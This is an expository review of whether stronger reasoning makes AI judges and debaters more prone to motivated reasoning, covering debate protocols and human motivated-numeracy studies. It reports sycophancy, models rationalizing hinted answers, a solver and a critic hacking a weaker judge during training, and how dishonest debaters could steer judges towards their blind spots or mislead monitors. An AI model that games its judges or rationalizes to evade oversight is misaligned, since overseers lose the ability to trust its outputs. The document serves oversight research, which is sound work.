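# Does greater reasoning ability make AI judges and debaters more motivated reasoners?

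## What motivated reasoning is and how AI debate works

Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion that the reasoner favours for some reason other than its truth. For example, a smoker might search for flaws in a study linking smoking to lung cancer, when they would have accepted the same methods if the study had found no link. Some psychologists have reported that people with greater reasoning ability or knowledge show more motivated reasoning, a finding called the sophistication effect.

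The finding matters for checking the work of AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever does the checking. One family of proposals has an AI system argue for an answer, or look for faults in another system's answer, while a person or a weaker AI system judges. Debate, the best known of these proposals, assumes that a true claim is easier to defend against an opponent than a false one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) test this assumption in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Where it holds, more capable systems give the judge better reasons, but if the sophistication effect carries over to machines, they may instead give the judge more convincing rationalizations. A more capable AI judge may also be quicker to rationalize its own first impression.

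In an early experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time when two people argued against each other, and 74% of the time when they heard only one person, who defended a wrong answer in half the sessions. The researchers compared these sessions with others in which OpenAI's GPT-4 did the arguing, and found evidence that greater skill at arguing helps the judge when the arguers face an opponent and harms the judge when they do not. People and GPT-4 also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

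### Kunda's definition

The usual starting point is Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and left open how the mind represents these. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion.

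Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Participants given these goals usually considered more alternatives and relied less on first impressions. But thinking more carefully did not always improve their judgments. In one experiment, participants who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant details sway their predictions more than others did, apparently because they thought harder about those details.

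Directional goals influence reasoning only within limits. On Kunda's account, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search memory for supporting facts without noticing that the search is one-sided. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, participants who came to think that introversion brings success recalled introverted episodes from their own lives faster than participants who came to think the opposite. Yet extraverts in every condition still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, because the memories available to participants limited how far the wish could change their self-image.

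Kunda suggested that motivation causes the bias, while the beliefs and rules of inference available to a person determine its size. Reasoning ability could therefore matter, because someone with more beliefs and rules to draw on might complete a case that another person would have to abandon.

### Error, prior belief, lying and the chain of thought

If someone misreads a table in the same way whichever result they hope for, the mistake is a plain error rather than motivated reasoning. To tell the two apart, Kunda gave the same message to people with opposite goals, or gave messages with opposite conclusions to people with the same goal, and checked whether their assessments differed.

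It is much harder to rule out the influence of a prior belief, meaning what a reasoner believed before seeing the evidence, whether or not a wish lies behind it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed. Such a judge will tend to reject the claim that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them, even if the judge does not care either way. In the 1970s critics argued that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning in this way. Kunda replied by citing experiments in which people changed their attitudes to fit something they had just done or said. The change disappeared when participants took a tranquillizer, which a purely intellectual process would not explain. There is no counterpart to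 that evidence for language models. Kunda also allowed that a wish may only prompt the question "Is my desired conclusion true?", after which an ordinary search for supporting facts leads the person to that conclusion. If so, the effects of wanting and expecting are hard to separate in people too.

Motivated reasoning also differs from lying, which means giving an answer other than the one you believe. A motivated reasoner believes the favoured answer and thinks it came from fair reasoning. Both liars and motivated reasoners can rationalize, which means producing reasons for an answer that something else has already settled.

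In language models, motivated reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it does not reflect what actually drove the answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), who applied Kunda's idea to reasoning models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, point out that a chain of thought can be entirely faithful and still be motivated. They trained a small model to favour particular kinds of choice, then gave it written principles demanding the opposite. In one case the principles called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff and dismissed the later one by suggesting that it might not even be needed in a year. Even if that text accurately records how the model reached its answer,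 the reasoning is still slanted.

### What could stand in for a motive

Language models can be tested for motivated reasoning even if they have no wishes. An experiment only needs something other than the evidence to push the answer in a known direction, so the term "directional goal" can also cover a trained tendency to reach a particular conclusion. The push can come from training, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment, from an instruction to argue for an assigned side, or from a user's stated opinion. A model's tendency to give the answer that the user or an authority seems to favour is called sycophancy.

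A model's own earlier answer may also bias its reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) inserted an answer into the conversation as though the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. Across three small models, the inserted answer shifted the models' answers more than an expert's opinion did. AI systems that grade work can show a related tendency called self-preference, rating their own outputs above equally good ones by others.

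There is also some evidence against reading human motives into these effects. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials of four political studies, including cues that had induced directional goals in people, such as a warning that participants would have to justify their party loyalty. The models' answers did not correlate strongly with the human pattern in any study. Such a cue should have little effect on a model without a party, but adding demographic details to the prompts, which the researchers tried with some models in one study, did not make the answers resemble the human pattern.

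### The paired-prompt test

Most experiments on models use a version of Kunda's comparison. The experimenter asks the same question with and without a detail that should not matter, and measures the shift in the answers:

> Which planet has the shorter day, Jupiter or Saturn?
>
> Which planet has the shorter day, Jupiter or Saturn? I think the answer might be Saturn.

The correct answer is Jupiter. If a model answers Jupiter to the plain question but Saturn when the user leans toward Saturn, it has shifted. The share of questions on which it switches this way measures the bias. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this wording for the user's view and, for comparison, a version in which a Stanford professor suggests the answer. The hint always favored an option the model had not chosen without a hint, and that option was wrong whenever the question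 had a correct answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Motivated and aligned responses both give the hinted answer, Saturn, so telling them apart requires also asking the model the plain question, without the hint.

Even when a model changes its answer only because someone stated an opinion, the change may be reasonable, because another person's opinion is usually some evidence. A model that is unsure may be right to give weight to a professor's view. Feng and colleagues found that models switched more often when their original answer had been wrong, which fits reasonable deference about as well as it fits sycophancy.

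The innocent explanation is less convincing when the model can check for itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges, which are language models that score answers or arguments or choose between them. These judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly and passed the work. When the prompt included a false note that a domain expert had already found the work incomplete, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but failed the work. Such notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. To avoid mistaking random variation for bias, the researchers ran each case three times with the note and three times without, and took the majority verdict for each set.

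### Critics, debate and consultancy

AI judges' verdicts can also serve as the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model as judge. They chose a weaker judge because developers may well use an older model to oversee the training of its successor. When the judge worked alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate, because it had learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. This failure is known as judge hacking.

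One remedy is a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's answer to help the judge. In this experiment, a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. But critics can hack judges too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example of a factual dispute, the agents debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, marks a thin rectangle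 and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that Alice can reveal.

The agents in the original game choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a false answer from the start. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues without an opponent for an answer that is wrong half the time by design. According to an analysis of judges' errors in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an AI judge that hears only one side tends to accept a plausible story, while a judge that hears no arguments tries to work out the answer itself,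 sometimes wrongly.

Irving and colleagues also worried about the judge, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. One remedy they suggested was to identify better judges and give their judgments more weight. They cited research in which cognitive ability partly predicted who was prone to this bias. The remedy assumes that more able judges are less biased. If the sophistication effect is real and general, the remedy could instead give more weight to the more biased judges.

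### Three predictions

"Abler reasoners are more motivated reasoners" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

"More motivated" could mean more biased, in which case a strong model would switch to Saturn more often than a weak one. If stronger models switched less often, that would count against this. Feng and colleagues found some evidence in that direction. On questions with a correct answer, reasoning step by step reduced sycophancy in five of six models. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, abandoned correct answers for the professor's suggestion 84% of the time when it answered directly and 21% of the time when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, rising from 16% to 25%. These figures compare each model with itself, so they measure the effect of more reasoning, not of greater reasoning ability. It also matters whether the extra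 reasoning can settle the question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tests whether reasoning reduces yielding specifically where it lets the model verify the user's claim.

A more able model may instead be just as biased but defend its conclusion more convincingly. For example, two models might both settle on Saturn after the hint, but the abler one writes an explanation that readers believe. A test of this would have a strong model and a weak model defend the same wrong conclusion. If the strong model's defence misleads judges no more often than the weak model's, the prediction fails. The judge's ability has to stay fixed too, because it can affect how often a defence succeeds. Howe and Carroll found that a small monitoring model correctly flagged some answers when it saw them without the reasoning behind them, but approved the same answers after reading that reasoning. A more capable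 monitor was misled in at most two of sixty cases.

The remaining possibility is that stronger reasoners resist correction more. If both models were shown a table of rotation periods, the weaker one would drop its answer of Saturn, while the stronger one would give reasons to doubt the table. The extreme form is belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further towards one's existing belief whatever the evidence. The prediction fails if stronger reasoners accept sound corrections at least as readily as weaker ones. A fair test also needs misleading corrections, because a reasoner should keep a correct answer under pressure. To cover both cases, Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a true general belief and half with a false one, then counted changes of mind in both directions after a debate.

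A model can satisfy one prediction but not another. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, reasoning usually made models less likely to follow the hint. When they did follow it, some of their explanations contained invented facts, faulty calculations or one-sided arguments that made the user's answer seem justified.

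## What theory predicts about ability and bias

Greater ability makes a reasoner better able both to find the truth and to reach a conclusion they already favour. Theories of reasoning differ on which effect is larger, and simple arithmetic shows why ability alone does not determine the answer.

### Stopping at a welcome answer

Suppose a homeowner hopes their house is worth more than $300,000, but it is worth exactly $300,000. They can estimate its value from recent sales nearby, and each new estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If they can make up to n estimates and stop at the first one above $300,000, they get the answer they want with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, which is 50% for one estimate, 75% for two and 94% for four. If they instead make all four estimates and average them, the average is above $300,000 only half the time, and its typical error is half that of a single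 estimate.

The contrast is sharper when the truth is unwelcome. In the right-hand half of this table, the house is worth less than $300,000, so a single estimate has only a 20% chance of exceeding that amount. Each percentage is the chance of ending with a welcome answer, and the averaging figures assume that errors follow a bell curve.

| Estimates available | Worth $300,000: stops early | Worth $300,000: averages | Worth less: stops early | Worth less: averages |
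|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 36% | 12% |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | 59% | 5% |

If ability means being able to produce more estimates, it makes the homeowner who stops early more biased and makes the one who averages the estimates more accurate. But ability may also make each estimate more precise. If the errors halve, a single estimate of the less valuable house exceeds $300,000 only about 5% of the time. Someone who stops early then gets a welcome answer 17% of the time with four tries, less often than someone whose estimates are less precise gets one with a single try. With eight tries, the figure rises to 31%. So among people who stop early, the abler ones could be more biased or less biased.

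The homeowner calculates every estimate honestly, and the bias comes only from when they stop, so a buyer who sees only the last estimate will find nothing wrong with it. A reasoning model could introduce the same bias by revising an estimate until it reaches the favoured side.

Resistance to correction is also an ambiguous sign of bias, because people who are better informed should change their minds less in response to new evidence. Someone who has averaged four estimates should give a new one a fifth of the weight, while someone with a single estimate should give a new one half.

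### Distrusting a study without wanting anything

People can also judge evidence unequally when they have no stake in the answer. Suppose Dana is 90% sure that a new reading programme helps pupils, and Eli is 10% sure. Both read a study that finds it does not help. Before reading it, each thought there was a 50% chance that the study was reliable. A reliable study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time.

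From Dana's point of view, a reliable study could have reached this finding in two ways. Either the programme works and the study is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or the programme does not work and the study is right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The total probability is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an unreliable study. By Bayes' rule, Dana should now think the study reliable with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 0.26. For Eli the calculation gives 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 0.62. Both began with the same trust in the study, but Eli now thinks it more than twice as likely to be reliable as Dana does.

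Dana and Eli both still treat the study as evidence against the programme. Dana's confidence that it works falls from 90% to 79%, and Eli's from 10% to about 5%. This calculation would not justify an increase in Dana's confidence.

More able readers may disagree more about the study. If Dana and Eli were careless and never thought to connect the study's finding with its quality, both would leave its reliability at 0.5, despite their different beliefs about the programme. Readers who know more may also start with firmer beliefs. If Dana and Eli began at 99% and 1%, their ratings would be 0.18 and 0.64. An experimenter who compared only the ratings would find that careful and knowledgeable readers favoured studies that agreed with them more than other readers did, and might report a sophistication effect even though no reader was motivated to reach a particular conclusion. This is why some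 studies of people try to control for prior belief.

### Reasons made for other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to decide whom to believe. On their argumentative theory, people are biased towards reasons that support their own side and settle for weak ones until someone objects, but examine other people's reasons more critically. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) recounts an observation that supports the argumentative theory. In abstract laboratory puzzles, people often fail to use the rule that if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false, yet they commonly use and understand it in the middle of an argument.

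If the theory is right, a lone reasoner uses their ability largely to build one side's case, and an opponent uses theirs to find faults in it. Suppose the homeowner now faces a buyer, who hopes for a low price and stops at the first estimate below $300,000. If both can make the same number of estimates, their biases cancel on average, and someone who hears both figures can judge the home's value better than someone who hears only one. But if the homeowner can make four estimates and the buyer only one, the homeowner will find a favourable figure 94% of the time and the buyer 50%, so a listener who averages their figures will tend to overestimate the value. How evenly ability is spread between the opponents therefore matters more to the listener than how much they have in total.

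An opponent helps less when the audience has already taken a side because, according to Mercier and Sperber, people readily accept arguments that fit their beliefs. It is also unclear how far the theory applies to machines, since it explains the difference between making and judging arguments by the purpose reasoning serves in human life. A language model might pick up the same habits from human writing, but the theory does not imply that it will judge another model's arguments more harshly than its own.

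### A chain of thought steered by a norm

Leibo and colleagues have their own account of how thinking longer can make bias worse. They treat a person as having a network in the brain that, like a language model, produces behaviour by continuing a pattern. Some of the norms that guide it are explicit, meaning that a person can put them into words and has to bring them to mind. One example is the rule that one should compare proportions instead of raw counts. Other norms are implicit. Repetition has built them into the network, so they affect behaviour without the person noticing, and reflection does little to change them. Leibo and colleagues treat deliberation as a long chain of thought.

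A longer chain of reasoning often helps. Leibo and colleagues use the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but someone who writes out the two equations gets the right answer, 5 cents.

In motivated reasoning, an implicit norm attached to a social identity guides the chain of thought. Leibo and colleagues wrote out the thoughts of an imaginary gun control supporter reading a table about whether a gun ban reduced crime. Among cities with the ban, more had a fall in crime than a rise, as the supporter expected. The supporter then remembers to compare proportions, and finds that crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban. They suspect a mistake in the calculation, then decide that the cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, return to the raw counts and conclude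 that the ban worked.

According to Leibo and colleagues, skill with numbers makes it easier to produce objections like the one about the cities. A less numerate supporter who stopped at the raw counts would have reached the same conclusion with a weaker defence, as in the second of the three predictions. But skill could also widen the gap between political camps. A numerate opponent of gun control would readily accept the comparison of proportions, while less numerate people on both sides might stop at the raw counts and agree with each other.

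There is some evidence that a verdict can be independent of its defence in this way. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in which a distracting mental task removed people's rationalizations but did not change their moral judgments.

The gun-control example is not clear-cut, because cities that adopt a ban may well differ from those that do not, and a reader with a strong prior belief but no political loyalty might raise the same objection. The supporter's later reliance on the raw counts is a better sign of bias, since the objection counts just as much against them. A larger problem is that the account fits both outcomes, since more thought removes an error in the bat-and-ball problem but protects one in the gun-ban example. It gives no way to tell beforehand which will happen, so it does not predict whether longer chains of thought will make a given model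 more or less biased.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Debate is meant to work even when the debaters are biased. Irving and colleagues expect each agent to do whatever wins, and argue that honesty wins because a liar has to defend every part of a false claim, while the opponent only has to refute one. In one of their examples, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears a full list of each place's merits, but if both agents always choose their best reply, the exchange the judge does hear is evidence about how other exchanges would have gone. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play, without understanding the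 moves.

Irving and colleagues support this with a proof from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A judge working alone can settle only the questions they can work out themselves. They can settle more by checking a proposed answer, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Each round of rebuttal widens the range of questions further. With enough rounds, debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

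For example, suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of her two figures must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure, Alice divides it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Alice can foresee this, so her best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

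In this game, greater ability helps the truth if both sides have it. Irving and colleagues warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute. They proposed having copies of the same model play both sides.

### When nobody can find the flaw

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which half of the count is wrong. With real debaters, a liar can exploit arguments whose faults nobody can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and gives an example it credits to earlier work by Barnes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into four groups and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test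 that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's four claims is false, but not which one. If he challenges one that is true, Alice defends it truthfully and wins.

Refuting the lie is now much harder than telling it. Alice needs no insight that Bob lacks, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Making both debaters more capable would not help unless they could then factor the number. Obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments, so the problem is not confined to mathematics.

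In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability, rather than find the false one. Alice then chooses which smaller claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she names the right direction.

In the example, Bob says at the start that the number is probably not prime, so Alice gains little when he agrees with that claim. When she presents her four groups, he gives each a 25% chance of containing the factor. Alice cannot tell which group contains it, so she will most likely pick one that does not, and Bob will be off by only 25 percentage points. If she divides that group into four and hides the flaw again, he will be off by at most about six points. Alice cannot profit from the flaw because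 she does not know where it is, though the same ignorance protected her before.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average winnings with computing effort comparable to hers. However, his effort grows exponentially with the number of parts she uses at each step, so she is allowed to divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error caused by the definition of stability, and three of the authors found and fixed it.

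Under the new protocol, an honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her smaller claims would not greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Up to a sixth of all the studies could turn out to have critical flaws and the majority would still stand. An argument that fails if any one of its many steps fails is much less stable. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish them from false arguments with the same structure.

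Before this work, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already removed the need for an honest debater who can simulate exponentially many steps. Their protocols also avoid obfuscation, but they require a debater to write out the whole argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol and proves which problems this kind of step-by-step debate can solve efficiently. In that protocol, Bob only has to understand the structure of an argument well enough to pick out the parts the outcome depends on. The proof treats the human judge as a black box that answers questions.

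### When the judge is predictably wrong

All these protocols end with a judge deciding a small question, and they lose much of their value if a liar can choose one that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of such questions. If the errors are random, a liar can expect to benefit about one time in twenty. If the judge always errs on the same questions, a debater who knows the pattern can steer towards them. Suppose each line of argument has an independent 5% chance of ending at one of these questions. A debater who can look ahead along 20 lines will find at least one that does with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 50 lines, the probability is 92%. This is the same formula as in the homeowner example, with the judge's blind spots in place of lucky estimates. An honest opponent can steer too, so the true figures would be lower, but extra ability on the liar's side raises them.

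In a 2026 paper on judge hacking, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata raised this objection to recursive debate, in which debaters keep dividing claims into smaller ones. Carro and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. On this view, a judge's high average score gives little assurance, because the outcome depends on how the judge does on the worst questions a debater can reach.

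A jury helps when its members make different mistakes. If three jurors each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if a shared bias gives each juror a 60% chance of being wrong on some question, adding jurors makes the verdict worse. A majority of three is then wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of seven 71%. Voudouris and colleagues recognized the danger of shared biases, and there are signs of such biases in AI judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that marked answers right or wrong, the best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

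Debaters can exploit a judge without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can argue accurately and win while choosing which truths the judge sees. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues with 369 people, rhetoric aimed at judges' biases moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Kenton and colleagues put a word limit on their critic, but acknowledged that this may leave it too little room to explain a subtle error.

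The theory's predictions therefore depend heavily on facts about judges. Irving and colleagues' proof implies that above some level of judging skill, the debaters' ability becomes the main limit on what debate can achieve, but they did not know whether people are above that level. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell likewise argued that debate usefully extends judges' abilities only if the judges meet a minimum standard, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report. Only experiments with people can establish whether they meet it, and those experiments need to use the kinds of question where people's prior beliefs are likely to be wrong.

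Such beliefs are a particular problem for debate because each debate follows only one line of argument. If Bob builds his case on premises that he and Alice both accept but the judge does not, a judge in Dana's position would trust Bob less. Irving and colleagues suggested that training, practice or different instructions might make people better judges. They also expected skilled debaters to learn to influence the judge's prior beliefs, which would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

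## Surveys and experiments on reasoning ability and bias in people

Researchers have looked for the sophistication effect in people mostly by asking Americans about politics. Party loyalty is useful for this because it pulls two large groups towards opposite conclusions about the same evidence. But people in different parties usually have different prior beliefs too, and much of the dispute about the effect is over whether party loyalty or prior beliefs explain the results.

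### The surveys and first experiments

Supporters of the two main American parties disagree about many matters of fact. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists surveys in which the disagreement was widest among people with more education, scientific knowledge, numerical skill or inclination to think analytically. The topics include climate change, vaccine safety, fracking, human evolution and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

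One of the best-known of these surveys is a 2012 study by Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, and his colleagues. Kahan reported in a blog post for the Cultural Cognition Project, which ran the survey, that the people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were also the most divided about climate change and nuclear power. If people disagreed about the risks of climate change because they did not understand the science, those people should have disagreed less.

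A survey like this cannot show why. People who follow science closely probably follow politics closely too, so they know better which view their party holds. Well-informed people on each side may also have read different things for years and drawn reasonable conclusions from them. Most of the surveys cover the same few issues, chiefly climate change, evolution and vaccination, which don't represent scientific questions in general well.

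Experiments can measure bias better by giving everyone the same information and changing only whether they welcome it. In a 2006 study, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had people evaluate arguments for and against public policies. People tended to rate the arguments for their own side as stronger, and this tendency was greatest among those who knew the most about politics. This fits Kunda's view that the size of the bias depends on the beliefs a person can draw on. But the strength of a policy argument is hard to judge, so some of the well-informed participants may simply have had good objections to the other side's arguments.

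Kahan's experiment, published in 2013, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems like the bat-and-ball puzzle, whose obvious answers are wrong. As Tappin and colleagues describe it, participants took the test and read that it measured open-minded and reflective thinking. Some were then told that people who accept climate change tend to score higher than sceptics, and others were told the reverse. Participants on the political left rated the test as more valid when told that people who accept climate change score higher, while those on the right rated it as more valid when told that sceptics do. The gap was widest among participants who had scored highest on the test.

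Here too there is no correct rating to compare the answers with. Someone who has long thought the other side closed-minded has a reason to doubt a test that suggests otherwise, even if they feel no loyalty to their own side. Most of the later argument is about the experiment that followed, because it asked a question with a right answer.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked which conclusion the results supported. Some participants saw a trial of a new skin cream:

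| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The right answer is that people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than non-users. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gives the percentages: 74.8% of the 298 users got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 non-users. The cream can look effective because many more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). Neither comparison accounts for the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

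Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Across the whole experiment, participants were right only 41% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Another group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. For them, the shortcuts suggested that the cream did harm, but the right answer was that it helped.

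The remaining participants saw the same four numbers with political labels. The rows were now cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. In the example version in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the cities without one and fell in 21. The table favours the ban, because crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of the others, although at first glance the ban seems to have made things worse.

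A liberal who supports gun control will dislike the quick answer to this table and may look again, while a conservative will like it and can stop there. Swapping the table's headings reverses their reactions. Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people did the harder calculation only when they disliked the result of the easy one. The homeowner who stops at the first welcome estimate has the same bias, but here only some people are able to produce a second estimate.

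To measure numeracy, the researchers used a set of word problems on which the average participant got 3.7 right. They then estimated how someone with seven correct answers would do compared with someone with three. On the skin-cream tables, numeracy helped people of all political views about equally. The next table shows how much it helped on the gun-ban tables, as the increase in the chance of a right answer, in percentage points:

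| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 16 to 20 percentage points, so the two on the right could easily be zero. Among highly numerate partisans, those who would welcome the right answer were 45 points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. Psychologists call this extra polarization among the numerate "motivated numeracy."

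More numerate people were no less accurate than others, even on the unwelcome tables. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome tables grew with numeracy because numerate people did better on the welcome ones. A highly numerate judge in this experiment would have been right more often than a less numerate one, but the judge's errors would have fallen more heavily on one side, which a debater could exploit.

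The size of the effect is uncertain. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could be as small as 4 or as large as 36. About 110 participants, the top tenth, scored seven or more, and they were spread over four versions of the problem. The estimate for them depends on a statistical model fitted to all participants. When a first study finds an effect despite a margin this wide, the estimate is often too high.

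Kahan and colleagues explain the result by how a belief affects the person who holds it. One citizen's opinion about a gun ban has no effect on crime, but an opinion that offends friends and colleagues may lose that citizen their trust. It can therefore be rational for each person to reason towards their group's view, even though everyone is worse off when they all do it. The theory predicts that the best reasoners will do this most effectively. It applies only to the few factual questions on which a person's answer has become a sign of group membership. It does not apply to antibiotics, for example, because Americans are not politically divided over them.

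One result in the same data points to prior belief instead. A participant of average numeracy and moderate politics was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. The researchers had not predicted this. They suggest that many participants of all political outlooks expected a gun ban to fail. If so, an expectation unrelated to party changed people's answers about as much as politics changed the answers of less numerate participants.

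Expectations could also produce the numeracy effect itself. People often check a surprising result more carefully than one they expected, and only numerate people will find anything when they check. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* critically examines the mechanism Kahan proposes, and its title reflects this kind of doubt.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found politically biased reasoning but did not find more of it among more numerate people. Kahan objected in an email to them, which the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He argued that calling the result a failed replication was misleading because their sample was smaller than his and varied less in numeracy and politics. A guest writer for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) also questioned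 whether the study was a convincing failure to replicate.

Kahan's argument was reasonable. The experiment had 55 participants, and dividing them by numeracy, politics and the version of the table they saw would leave only a few people in some groups, so it could easily have missed an effect of 20 points. Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, also repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and found the effect again. Connor and colleagues point out that a successful replication by a different laboratory would be more persuasive.

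Connor and colleagues tried the experiment on 746 people, most of them British, using a table about whether stricter border checks made recent immigrants more or less radical. Participants' politics influenced their answers. People with egalitarian views, for instance, were less likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the stricter checks worked. But the bias was no larger among more numerate participants, and the estimated effect of numeracy on the bias was close to zero on both political scales.

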